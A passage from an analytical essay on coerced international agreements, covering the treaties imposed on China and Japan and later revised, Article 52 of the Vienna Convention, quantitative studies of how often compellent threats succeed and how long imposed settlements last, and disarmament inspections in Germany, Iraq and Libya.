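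These changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The benefits went mainly to the court and the merchants. Crowds repeatedly attacked missionaries, and in 1900 the court itself joined the Boxer rising against foreigners and declared war on the treaty powers.

In Japan, the government that signed the treaty was distinct from the groups that resisted it. Townsend Harris, the consul who had arrived under the Convention of Kanagawa, commanded no fleet. He argued that British and French ships would soon come from China with harsher demands, and that Japan would do better to settle with him first. The Harris Treaty of 29 July 1858 opened more ports, fixed import duties and placed Americans in Japan under their consul's court. Ii Naosuke, the shogunate's chief minister, had it signed even though the emperor in Kyoto had refused to approve it.

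Samurai killed Ii in March 1860, Harris's interpreter in 1861 and a British merchant, Charles Richardson, in 1862. Foreign demand had pushed up the price of silk and other goods, so the treaty hurt many people who had no share in the trade. In 1863 the emperor ordered the expulsion of foreigners, and the domain of Chōshū fired on American, French and Dutch ships in the Strait of Shimonoseki. The shogunate, which had signed the treaty, could not make Chōshū observe it.

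British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the seat of the Satsuma domain, in August 1863 over Richardson's death. In September 1864 seventeen British, French, Dutch and American ships destroyed the batteries at Shimonoseki. The emperor approved the treaties in 1865, with another foreign squadron anchored near Osaka.

Satsuma and Chōshū then bought foreign arms and ships, and in 1868 they overthrew the shogunate. Many of their supporters had wanted to expel the foreigners, but the new government announced that it would honour the treaties. The bombardments had shown the domains the damage that resistance would bring, but the American victory at Ganghwa in 1871 hardened Korean policy. Defeat alone therefore does not explain Japan's decision. The Japanese domains also had a rival at home, and foreign trade helped them defeat it. Once in power they needed foreign recognition, revenue and machinery,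 and repudiating the treaties would have put all of these at risk.

### Clauses that extend concessions to other powers

Britain's 1843 supplementary treaty with China contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitled Britain to any privilege China granted another country. The United States and France obtained similar clauses from China the next year, and so gained from British victories without having fought China themselves. The United States later obtained such a clause from Japan as well.

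These clauses gave several powers a stake in the same concessions, and the powers sometimes enforced them together, as they did with the fleet at Shimonoseki. A target could not easily win over one power with a new concession, because the others would claim it too. But this also made each concession a greater burden on the target. In 1854 Britain used its clause, which was meant to preserve its gains, to claim the right to renegotiate after twelve years, which the Americans had in their own treaty with China. China resisted, and British demands for revision became one of the causes of the second war.

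Shared privileges also hindered peaceful change. In 1878 the United States agreed to restore Japan's control of its tariffs, but only if the other treaty powers did the same. They did not, so the agreement never took effect.

### Revision by consent

The treaty powers gave Japan some early relief. In 1862 Britain agreed to postpone the opening of Edo, Osaka and two ports until 1868, and other powers followed. The postponement formally preserved foreigners' rights while giving the shogunate time to deal with its opponents. The Harris Treaty also allowed either party to request revision from July 1872, although the other did not have to agree.

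Japan mainly wanted to end the consular courts and regain control of its tariffs, which an 1866 agreement had held to about 5 percent. A mission to America and Europe in 1871–73 failed to win new terms. In 1887 the foreign minister resigned after an outcry against his plan to put foreign judges in Japanese courts, and in 1889 his successor lost a leg to a bomb. Domestic opposition now came from people who thought the proposed revisions conceded too much.

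Japan adopted new legal codes modeled on European ones, which weakened the argument that foreigners needed their own courts. On 16 July 1894, Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan from 1899. In return, Japan opened the interior of the country to British residents and trade. Other powers made similar treaties, and new agreements in 1911 restored Japan's full control over its tariffs.

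Japan kept an unwelcome treaty, with changes, for about four decades, then replaced it by consent. Its growing strength helped, as Fearon's result on lopsided terms would suggest. But Britain signed the 1894 treaty before Japan defeated China, so that victory cannot explain Britain's decision. The right to ask for revision did not compel anyone to grant it, but it gave Japanese governments a goal they could pursue without repudiating the treaty, and the prospect of equal treatment was a reason to keep observing the old terms.

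China had less success revising its treaties. In 1869 the British minister in Beijing, Rutherford Alcock, negotiated a revision that would have let China charge higher duties on opium and post a consul in Hong Kong. British merchants objected, and London refused to ratify it. China regained control of its tariffs only around 1930. Britain and the United States gave up their special courts in China in 1943, when they were its allies against Japan.

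### Article 52 and its limits

Yáñez-Barnuevo (2022), in *La nulidad de los tratados impuestos mediante coacción ilícita, en perspectiva histórica*, explains why most nineteenth-century European lawyers would have considered coerced treaties valid. They held that states had a sovereign right to use force and no judge above them, and that international relations would become unstable if a defeated state could later challenge its peace treaty. Some writers, especially in Latin America, disagreed, and their view gained ground as states restricted the right to make war, first after 1919 and then in the United Nations Charter.

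The lawyers who drafted Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties disagreed about who should decide that a coerced treaty was invalid. In 1953, Hersch Lauterpacht proposed requiring a declaration from the International Court of Justice. Humphrey Waldock later suggested letting the coerced state accept the treaty afterwards. Most members of the International Law Commission, the UN body drafting the article, opposed this because the state might still be under the same pressure. The article therefore makes a coerced treaty void, and the victim cannot make it valid by tolerating it.

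A separate article protects measures taken against an aggressor under the Charter, so a state that starts a war cannot use the Convention to escape the consequences.

Economic pressure was the most contested issue at the Vienna conference. Many African and Asian delegations wanted the word "force" to include it. Yáñez-Barnuevo, a member of the Spanish delegation, describes a compromise that left the word unqualified and addressed economic and political coercion in a separate declaration. Delegates then approved Article 52 with no votes against. A treaty that a government signs to end an embargo is therefore not void under Article 52, even if the embargo did more harm than a naval demonstration would have.

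### Iceland's claim of duress

The International Court considered such a claim in a dispute over fish. In 1958 Iceland announced that foreigners could no longer fish within twelve miles of its coast. Britain sent frigates to escort its trawlers. Time's *Iceland the Codfish War* describes the frigates as far more powerful than Iceland's one-gun patrol boats. But Iceland had leverage because it belonged to NATO and hosted an important American airbase at Keflavik. Britain also had to keep paying for its patrols. Hansard's *Fishery Protection Icelandic Waters* puts the cost of extra fuel and the upkeep of a supply tanker at about £200,000 for the six months to March 1961.

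The two governments settled that month. Britain dropped its objection to the twelve-mile limit, and Iceland let British vessels fish in parts of the outer six miles for three years. Iceland also promised six months' notice of any further extension and agreed that either side could take a dispute over such an extension to the Court. Hansard (1961) records that the settlement went to Iceland's parliament before the governments exchanged notes.

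In 1971 Iceland announced that it would extend its fishing limit again, and it later set the new limit at fifty miles. Britain took the dispute to the Court. Iceland refused to appear, but its foreign minister wrote that the two governments had made the 1961 agreement "under extremely difficult circumstances", while the Royal Navy was using force to oppose the earlier limit.

In *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), the International Court of Justice accepted the rule in Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, which voids treaties procured by the unlawful threat or use of force, as existing law, although the Convention had not yet come into force. But the Court would not act on "a vague general charge unfortified by evidence". In its view, the negotiating history showed that both sides had bargained freely and as equals. Iceland had first preferred arbitration and had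 resisted the British wording on access to the Court for about two months before accepting it.

That history came largely from British records, since Iceland had submitted none. Judge Luis Padilla Nervo, the only dissenter, argued that a great power's navy could exert pressure just by being present. His point is serious, because the most effective threats leave little written evidence. Still, it is hard to call the agreement imposed, because it gave Iceland the twelve-mile limit that Britain had sent its ships to oppose.

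Britain's win in court did not restore the agreement. Iceland enforced the fifty-mile limit by cutting trawlers' fishing gear, and British frigates returned in May 1973. In November the two governments made an interim agreement, which the International Court of Justice (1974) notes was "without prejudice to the legal position" of either. Iceland extended its limit to 200 miles in 1975, and Britain accepted it in 1976 after another winter of collisions.

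### Whether illegality shortens a treaty's life

Legality alone does not keep a treaty in force. The Treaty of Nanking was valid by the standards of its time, but China began evading the Canton clause almost at once. The Court upheld Iceland's promise, but Iceland disregarded it. Each government acted when keeping its promise had become more burdensome than breaking it. In its letter to the Court, Iceland mentioned the Royal Navy in one sentence and relied mainly on the growing exploitation of its fishing grounds and the argument that the agreement had already served its purpose.

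China behaved similarly in 1926, when it denounced its 1865 commercial treaty with Belgium. No rule like Article 52 yet existed, so China appealed mainly to the need for revision and to changed conditions. Belgium was a sensible first target because it could do much less to punish China than Britain or Japan could. Belgium took the matter to the international court at The Hague but then negotiated a new treaty.

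The Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain, France and Italy accepted Germany's annexation of the Czechoslovak borderlands, shows how late a legal judgement can come. Germany broke the agreement within six months by occupying Prague in March 1939. According to Yáñez-Barnuevo, two Dutch tribunals refused in 1956 to give effect to a German–Czechoslovak nationality treaty that had followed from it. West Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed only in 1973 to treat the Munich Agreement as void between them. Their decision mattered for citizenship, property and political relations, but it came too late to affect how long the agreement lasted.

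Illegality can still affect the yearly choice. Third countries may refuse to recognise the treaty or to help enforce it, which lowers q, and domestic courts may disregard it, as the Dutch tribunals did. A government can also defend repudiation to other states more easily by presenting it as a return to the law. These effects should be strongest where the coercer depends on foreign banks, courts or allies to collect what the treaty gave it, and weaker where it can enforce the terms with its own garrison.

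Article 52 may also prevent some coerced treaties, or lead governments to use sanctions where they would once have sent a fleet. A study of signed treaties would miss that effect. Among the treaties here, the legal argument was mostly useful to governments that already had other reasons to leave.

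## How often threats succeed and imposed settlements last

The treaties that foreign fleets won in China, Japan and Korea show how coerced agreements can hold or break down, but they are too few to show how often either happens. To estimate this, some political scientists count threats and check whether the targets complied. Others follow pairs of states after a dispute and measure how long they stay at peace. Published success rates for threats range from about 7 percent to about half, mostly because researchers count different things.

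### Sechser's 210 threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) compiles 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded something of another and threatened to use force. The target complied fully in 87 (41.4 percent).

Sechser counts an episode only if one state explicitly demanded a material change in the existing situation from another and threatened military action, in words or through visible manoeuvres, if the target refused. The two states must not already be at war with each other. He does not require a deadline, because few threats carry an explicit one. He keeps threats that look like bluffs or pretexts in hindsight, since the target may not have known that at the time. Each new threat starts a new episode, so the disputes over German reparations after the First World War appear several times, while a long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 appears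 once.

The dataset leaves out faits accomplis. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island (Imia in Greek, Kardak in Turkish), and each warned the other to drop its claim. Either government could have complied by doing nothing, so Sechser treats such warnings as deterrence. For the same reason, he excludes the Soviet attempt to install missiles in Cuba before anyone noticed, but includes Kennedy's demand that Moscow remove them. The 41 percent success rate therefore does not apply to states that act first and dare the other side to respond. An uninvited survey is included only if it came with a demand and a threat.

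Sechser also records whether the target complied separately from whether the challenger got what it wanted by force. The Gulf crisis of 1990–91, which Pape classified differently from George and Simons, therefore counts as a failed threat followed by a successful war. A threat still counts as a failure if the target later did what the challenger wanted for another reason. For example, Iran released its American hostages in 1981, after the American threat had faded.

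Challengers that outspent their targets on the military succeeded 36 percent of the time, and the others 60 percent. Threats succeeded half the time when the challenger mobilised or staged a show of force, and one time in eight when it did not. Democracies did no better than other governments. Sechser offers these figures as a first look, without adjusting for other differences between the cases. A government that cares strongly about a demand is more likely to move troops, so the target may be responding to that determination rather than to the troops.

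### Why the same threats also give 30 percent

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann used the same dataset to test whether nuclear weapons help a coercer. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use military force, so they put the overall success rate at just over 30 percent. They also count each challenger separately when several states made a threat together, which turns the 210 episodes into 242 pairs of states.

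In 1968 the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms. Sechser's article counts the demand as a success because Czechoslovakia complied. Under the stricter rule in *Standoffs*, it is a failure because Czechoslovakia complied only after some fighting. The lower figure is the better guide for a government that wants to avoid using force at all.

Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in 20 percent of cases and other challengers in 32 percent. After adjustment for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, the estimates were 29 and 41 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The researchers argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory or rescuing hostages, and that using them would do a coercer so much harm that few targets believe the threat. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear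 compellence succeeded 30 percent of the time. But they expect a large nuclear advantage to help in crises where the governments had not taken the arsenals into account before the crisis began.

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion using the International Crisis Behavior dataset, an older collection of crises. One of these researchers, writing at Duck of Minerva, calls that dataset well tested and accuses Sechser and Fuhrmann of careless research. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85 percent of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. For example, it records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. Their objection is persuasive on the narrow question of whether threats work, because crises without threats cannot answer it. The older data may still show whether nuclear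 states get their way without threatening anyone.

### American and Western attempts since the Cold War

Accounts of *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), a set of case studies edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, report three different results. Art said at a June 2003 briefing that American coercive diplomacy had succeeded 20 percent of the time, according to a summary by the book's publisher, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Norton (2004), in a review of the book, gives Art's conclusion as failure in two attempts out of three. Cebul and colleagues describe 15 cases with no complete success and more failures than partial successes.

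The three accounts are compatible if some cases were neither clear successes nor clear failures. For example, ten failures, three partial successes and two unclassifiable cases would fit all three accounts. That breakdown is only a guess, but it shows why a two-thirds failure rate does not imply a one-third success rate.

Several of the cases are hard to classify. In 1994, for example, the United States threatened North Korea over its nuclear programme and then offered it a deal, the Agreed Framework. Art's study classifies this as a failure, partly because inducements did more than threats and partly because North Korea later cheated. Robert Gallucci, who worked on the negotiations, disagreed at the USIP briefing. He said that the threats had won some concessions, that officials had always expected some cheating, and that they had aimed to stop the known programme. William Drennan, who wrote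 the book's chapter on Korea, argues that North Korea was the side that coerced successfully.

The line between coercion and war is unclear in the cases of Haiti and Kosovo. Haiti's military ruler, Raoul Cédras, agreed to step down in 1994 only after he had confirmation that an invasion force was on its way. Norton asks whether that was a last-minute success for coercion or a very short war. He also thinks NATO's 1999 bombing over Kosovo may have been coercive diplomacy throughout, because NATO chose its targets carefully and increased the pressure in stages.

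Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, examined 37 Western attempts between 1990 and 2005 to stop aggression, weapons programmes or terrorism, and separated temporary compliance from lasting compliance. Fifteen attempts won compliance, but in ten of those the target soon defied the coercer again. Of the five lasting successes, Haiti in 1994 and Libya in 2003 involved no use of force in that round of pressure. The other three, against the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, Iraq in 1996 and Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, followed limited force.

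Some datasets count a threat as a success even if its effect was temporary. In February 1994, the Bosnian Serbs withdrew heavy weapons from around Sarajevo under a Western threat. *Standoffs* counts this as a success because they complied. Jakobsen calls it a temporary success, and Western governments were threatening the Bosnian Serbs again by April.

Fifteen out of 37 is about 41 percent, the same as Sechser's figure, but the match is a coincidence because Jakobsen includes sanctions without an explicit threat of force and allows limited force as long as the target can still fight on when it gives in. His lasting successes make up about 14 percent of the attempts, which may be slightly too low. When a target breaks its word, the coercer often tries again, which adds another attempt, while a lasting success ends the series. Iraq and Serbia account for many of the 37 attempts for this reason.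 Two attempts, against Iran and North Korea, were also still under way when he wrote.

Jakobsen argues that a coercer needs a credible threat to defeat the target quickly and with little loss, a deadline, assurances against further demands, and an inducement. Western governments met all four conditions in six of their attempts to stop aggression, and all six won at least temporary compliance. They never met all four against a weapons programme, because they could not threaten to destroy one quickly and with little loss. The record supports his conditions more clearly for getting compliance than for keeping it. Pakistan agreed in 2001 to stop supporting the Taliban under a policy that met all four, but Jakobsen counts its compliance as temporary too.

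The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) gives a more favourable figure. It covers more than 100 American uses of force short of war between 1991 and 2018, and finds that they succeeded about as often as they failed. But it includes attempts to deter governments from acting, which seems to be easier than making them change course. Two earlier studies of deterrence that Sechser cites found success rates of 59 and 50 percent.

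The Stimson study also found that vague demands made success less likely and that moving forces in from outside the region made it more likely. Sanctions were associated with failure, perhaps because they suggested that Washington did not want to fight, or because it imposes them mainly on its most stubborn opponents, who would have resisted anyway.

Pauly estimates in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states prevail only a third of the time. He attributes many of the failures to targets expecting punishment whether or not they comply, which supports Cebul and colleagues' emphasis on assurances.

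### The fall in success after 1945

In *Compellence*, Dziubinski (2004) used a large database of militarised disputes to identify 1,558 attempts by one state to compel another between 1816 and 2001. Only 105, or 6.7 percent, succeeded. The success rate was 16.8 percent up to the end of the Second World War and 2.1 percent afterwards.

Dziubinski's figures are low in large part because of how he defines attempts and successes. He counts an attempt whenever a state that wanted to change the existing situation threatened, displayed or used force, even if it made no explicit demand. He counts it as a success only if the target yields before either side has made real gains on the battlefield, or if the challenger wins without using force. Compromises and stalemates count as failures. The underlying database contains many border clashes and similar incidents, and Sechser could match only 6.6 percent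 of its disputes since 1918 to a compellent threat. Many of Dziubinski's failures were therefore probably not attempts at coercion as Sechser defines it.

That can't fully explain the fall, because Dziubinski applied the same rules to both periods. But the kind of dispute may have changed. Recorded attempts rose from about eight a year in 1914–45 to about 18 a year in 1946–89, as the number of states grew. If a larger share of them were minor clashes, the success rate would have fallen even if serious threats worked as well as before.

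Dziubinski gives much of the credit to the United States, which supported governments that resisted Soviet pressure and promoted a norm against compellence. He thinks leaders kept attempting compellence partly because an attempt could help them at home. The norm developed in the same years as the legal rule that became Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, but nuclear arsenals, permanent alliances and dozens of newly independent states also emerged then, so their effects cannot be separated using a single drop at one date.

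He also compares states with robbers. In the United States in 2000, robbers completed about 320,000 of 520,000 robberies without injuring the victim. A robber and a victim usually don't expect to meet again, so the victim can hand over a wallet without worrying about further demands, but a government can seldom concede without that worry.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
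| Sechser | 210 threats, 1918–2001 | Full compliance | 41% |
| *Standoffs* | The same threats, as 242 pairs | Full compliance without force | Just over 30% |
| Jakobsen | 37 Western attempts, 1990–2005 | Compliance that lasts | 14% |
| Stimson Center | Over 100 American operations, 1991–2018 | American aims met, including deterrence | About 50% |
| Dziubinski | 1,558 attempts, 1816–2001 | Target yields with little or no fighting | 7% |

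### Threats that nobody had to make

All these rates cover only threats that governments chose to make. If governments make threats mainly in unusually hard or unusually easy cases, the rates will be misleading, a problem statisticians call a selection effect.

Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes. In 50 of them the other side gives way after a quiet request, because it knows what would follow a refusal. The strong state makes threats in the remaining 50, and 15 opponents comply. A weaker state also has 100 disputes, but only five opponents give way quietly. It threatens the 20 others most likely to comply, and 12 do. The strong state's threats have succeeded 30 percent of the time and the weaker state's 60 percent, yet the strong state has got its way in 65 disputes and the weaker one in 17. These invented numbers would produce a pattern much like the one Sechser found for military spending,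 even if strength always helped a state get its way.

Goliath's Curse gives a competing explanation, that strong challengers underestimate how much the target would lose by complying. Both explanations could be true, and success rates alone cannot distinguish between them.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for selection effects in three ways. They first checked whether nuclear states had made harder demands, and found that 51 percent of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other challengers. They then compared high-stakes and low-stakes threats separately. Finally, they used a model that jointly estimates whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat succeeds. Nuclear weapons brought no consistent advantage in any of these tests.

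The tests make a simple selection effect less likely, but they can't rule out every version. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* points out that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons, and their threats might fail more often for those reasons. In the same discussion, Kyle Beardsley questions how states are classified as challengers, citing the Cuban missile crisis. Sechser lists the United States as the challenger, but an earlier dataset lists the Soviet Union because it had sent the missiles.

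### Peace after imposed settlements

Most studies of threats do not track how long peace lasts afterward. Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, examined the peace that followed 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. They followed each pair until a new dispute broke out or the data ended, and used survival analysis to estimate how each factor changed the risk of a new dispute.

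Imposed settlements were the most stable kind. The outcome of the dispute, such as a victory or a stalemate, had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the type of settlement. This evidence suggests that a long peace can follow an involuntary settlement, and it is a reason for caution about assuming that negotiated terms last longer because both sides agreed to them.

*Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal* (Peterson and Quackenbush 2010) suggests one reason why some imposed settlements last longer than others. In data from 1885 to 2000, trade between former opponents reduced the risk of renewed conflict after an imposed settlement. Trade had no overall effect after a negotiated settlement or when there was no settlement. Similarly, after 1868 foreign trade gave Japan's new government a reason to keep treaties it disliked.

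Outside pressure for a ceasefire has a more mixed record. In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, Pechenkina (2020) studied ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. She expected pressure that demanded little of outsiders to achieve less than pressure that demanded more. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down, and military pressure with longer peace. Economic pressure had no long-run effect, although most of it was combined with diplomatic sanctions. Because outsiders may choose to intervene in particular kinds of war, Pechenkina also compared otherwise similar ceasefires with and without pressure, and the results held.

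Other research has found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure are more likely to fail, and that ceasefires last longer after wars in which the battles consistently favoured one side. If each side still thinks it could win, a mediator who stops the fighting early leaves both with a reason to start again.

These results make sense given what the target has learned by the time it accepts the terms. A government that has lost a war knows roughly what another would bring and usually has fewer forces left to fight it. In the yearly choice between keeping and breaking a treaty, it has good evidence that qD is large. A government that signs because of a threat has learned much less. Its army is intact, and it may doubt that the coercer would have attacked or will come back. When outsiders impose a ceasefire, their pressure may end long before the dispute does, and the commitment problem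 between the belligerents remains. Military pressure may work better because it is harder to mistake for a passing interest.

The long peace after imposed settlements is therefore not evidence that treaties signed under naval threat will last. Some imposed settlements follow threats alone, but others follow battlefield defeat. Victors may also be able to impose terms only on opponents too weak to fight again, in which case that weakness would explain some of the peace. Quackenbush and Venteicher partly address this by controlling for the outcome of each dispute, but a category such as "victory" does not measure how much strength the loser had left.

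### Peace is not the same as observance

Studies of recurring conflict measure whether two states fight or threaten each other again, not whether they keep their agreement. Officials at Canton broke their promise by keeping the British out for years without a war, so a measure of peace would miss the breach. In Japan, the same measure could count the treaties as failures because of the serious fighting at Shimonoseki, even though they survived.

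Peace can also last because the weaker state no longer exists. Korea could not start a dispute with Japan after Japan annexed it in 1910, but that is not evidence that Japan had kept the Treaty of Ganghwa.

None of the studies above measures durability in the full sense, which would require checking every clause of each coerced agreement against the earlier tests of durability each year. Recording the Treaty of Nanking only as "kept" or "broken", for example, would hide that China paid the indemnity but resisted the clause on Canton.

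## Weapons inspections under compulsion: Germany, Iraq, Libya and Syria

Disarmament leaves an unusually detailed record of whether a coerced government keeps its word, because inspectors report on it for years. Germany admitted Allied inspectors after losing the First World War, and Iraq admitted UN inspectors after losing the Gulf War. Libya in 2003 and Syria in 2013 agreed to disarm under pressure, without being invaded. All four governments gave up large quantities of weapons but hid something from inspectors.

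Inspection demands more of the target than signing a treaty does. A minister can sign quickly under military threat, but inspectors need guards to open gates, scientists to answer questions and clerks to find files, day after day. The target also knows far more about its weapons than the inspectors do. Full disclosure can be dangerous, because an enemy air force could use a complete list of weapons sites to choose targets. If inspectors find no weapons, hostile neighbours learn that they have less to fear.

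Weapons inspections begin with the target declaring its weapons, factories and stores. Inspectors then need access to those places and to any others they suspect. They check the declaration against what they find and against other evidence, such as import records. If the declaration doesn't match the evidence, somebody has to settle the dispute, and if the target is at fault, somebody has to impose a penalty. A false declaration sends inspectors to the wrong places, and even good inspectors achieve little if nobody will act on their reports. The target's easiest course is often to surrender what the inspectors already know about and leave the rest undeclared.

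### Germany, 1920–1927

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919 under threat of invasion. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. The Military Inter-Allied Commission of Control, under the French general Charles Nollet, began work in January 1920. Germany had to tell the commission where to find arms depots, forts and munitions factories. By its own count, the commission supervised the destruction of about 33,000 guns, 87,000 machine guns and more than four million rifles.

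Allied troops were already occupying the Rhineland, which made threats of further occupation believable. At Spa in July 1920, the Allies threatened to occupy more German territory if Germany missed its disarmament deadlines. In May 1921, they gave Germany six days to accept their terms on disarmament and reparations, or they would occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region. Germany accepted, and the Bavarian home guards, which the Bavarian government had been protecting, disbanded that summer.

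France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations. German officials then stopped cooperating with the weapons inspectors, and inspections largely ceased for about a year. The Allies had therefore lost access for inspections by enforcing reparations, and they had already carried out the threat of occupying the Ruhr, which had worked in 1921.

The inspectors resumed a general survey in September 1924 and found many violations. The army was training short-term recruits, its forbidden general staff was working under another name, and some arms factories had not converted to civilian production. The Allies therefore delayed their withdrawal from the Cologne zone, due in January 1925. But Britain wanted a political settlement with Germany more than it wanted every clause enforced. After the Locarno treaties of October 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders,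 the Allies left Cologne with some of their demands unmet.

The commission had even less hope of stopping what Germany did abroad. German pilots trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925, and a company in the Netherlands designed submarines for the German navy. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the army's secret dealings with Moscow. That month the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, and it left early in 1927. The League of Nations inherited a right to investigate German armaments but never used it.

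The inspectors had discovered and reported much of the evasion, so the failure was mainly in penalizing it. Even so, Germany could not have fought a major war in the 1920s. But it had preserved designs, skills and trained officers, which were easier to hide than artillery and helped Hitler rearm quickly after 1933.

### Iraq, 1991–1998

Security Council Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. It had fifteen days to declare what it possessed. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would carry out inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would handle nuclear matters. The Council would lift its embargo on Iraqi exports once Iraq had met these obligations.

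Iraq declared only some of its chemical weapons and missiles, and denied having any biological or nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September, when 44 inspectors refused to hand back documents about the nuclear programme, Iraqi forces surrounded them in a Baghdad car park for four days. The Security Council supported the inspectors, and Iraq let them leave with the documents.

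That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons. It admitted to some of this destruction in March 1992, but the surviving records were poor, and inspectors digging through the remains could not establish exactly how much it had destroyed.

UNSCOM reported that it had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and over 3,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals. The inspectors probably eliminated more of these weapons than the coalition's bombers had.

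Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years. Inspectors then found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, much more than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq quickly admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents. It led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

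The inspectors then looked for evidence of concealment itself, which took them into the buildings of Saddam's security services. Iraq had good reason to fear spying, because American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders, as newspapers reported in early 1999. Iraq restricted access to presidential sites, compromised with the UN in February 1998, and ended all cooperation on 31 October. It backed down two weeks later, when American bombers were already in the air. In December UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing it. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, hitting many of the security and military organisations that had guarded Saddam.

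By then Iraq had little reason to expect any reward for full compliance. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had said in March 1997 that the United States would not agree to lift sanctions merely because Iraq met its weapons obligations. On the day Iraq ended cooperation, President Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. Resolution 687 offered an end to the embargo, but the United States could veto any decision to lift it.

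### Why nobody believed Iraq in 2003

After almost four years without inspections, Iraq agreed in September 2002 to let inspectors return, as the United States threatened war. In November, the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply in Resolution 1441. A new UN commission under Hans Blix carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites from 27 November to 18 March 2003, and Iraq usually gave inspectors prompt access. They found a few empty chemical warheads and supervised the destruction of 72 missiles whose range slightly exceeded the permitted limit, but they found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

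Blix could not certify that Iraq had disarmed. One Iraqi document suggested that the country had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed. Iraq also could not prove that it had destroyed its anthrax. The United States invaded two days after the inspectors left. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and had not resumed production. Troops found only chemical munitions from before the Gulf War. Saddam had no stockpiles to declare, though he had hoped to revive the programmes once sanctions ended.

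A short calculation helps to explain why so many inspections persuaded so few people. Suppose an outside government puts the probability that the target is hiding weapons at P, and the probability that a search would miss them at m. If the search finds nothing, the government should revise P to

P × m ÷ (P × m + 1 − P)

Suppose a government puts the probability that the target is hiding weapons (P) at 0.8 and the chance that inspectors would miss them (m) at 0.2. An empty search then lowers the probability of hidden weapons to about 44 percent. If the government thinks the target hides things so well that m is 0.8, the probability falls only to 76 percent. Iraq's disclosures in 1995 raised both P and m, because they were closer to the truth than anything it had said before and so revealed how long it could deceive inspectors.

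Iraq's secret destruction in 1991 made this worse, because inspectors could not tell an honest account of it from a false one. South Africa also dismantled six nuclear bombs in secret, before President de Klerk announced it in March 1993, but the IAEA came to accept its account. South Africa had better records of its nuclear material, and its leaders wanted the inspectors to find everything.

According to the Survey Group, Saddam wanted inspectors to believe he had disarmed, but he avoided proving it because he thought uncertainty about his weapons would deter Iran. Some of his generals learned only in December 2002 that Iraq had no chemical weapons. Proof might not have saved him, because several American officials wanted to remove him for other reasons, and inspections that found nothing did little to change their minds.

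### Libya's decision of December 2003

Libya announced on 19 December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The following month American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of nuclear documents and components to Tennessee. Libya then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared roughly 25 tonnes of mustard agent to the convention's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By March 2004 Libya had crushed more than 3,500 unfilled bombs in front of inspectors.

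American officials credited the Iraq war, and the timing partly supports them. Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion. That October, Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the nuclear programme hard to deny. American and British specialists visited Libyan weapons sites soon afterwards.

But Libya had been seeking a way out of isolation for years. The Security Council had imposed sanctions in 1992 for the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya handed over two suspects in 1999 and offered in secret talks to discuss its chemical weapons, but American officials wanted the Lockerbie case settled first. The Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya agreed to pay the victims' families up to $2.7 billion.

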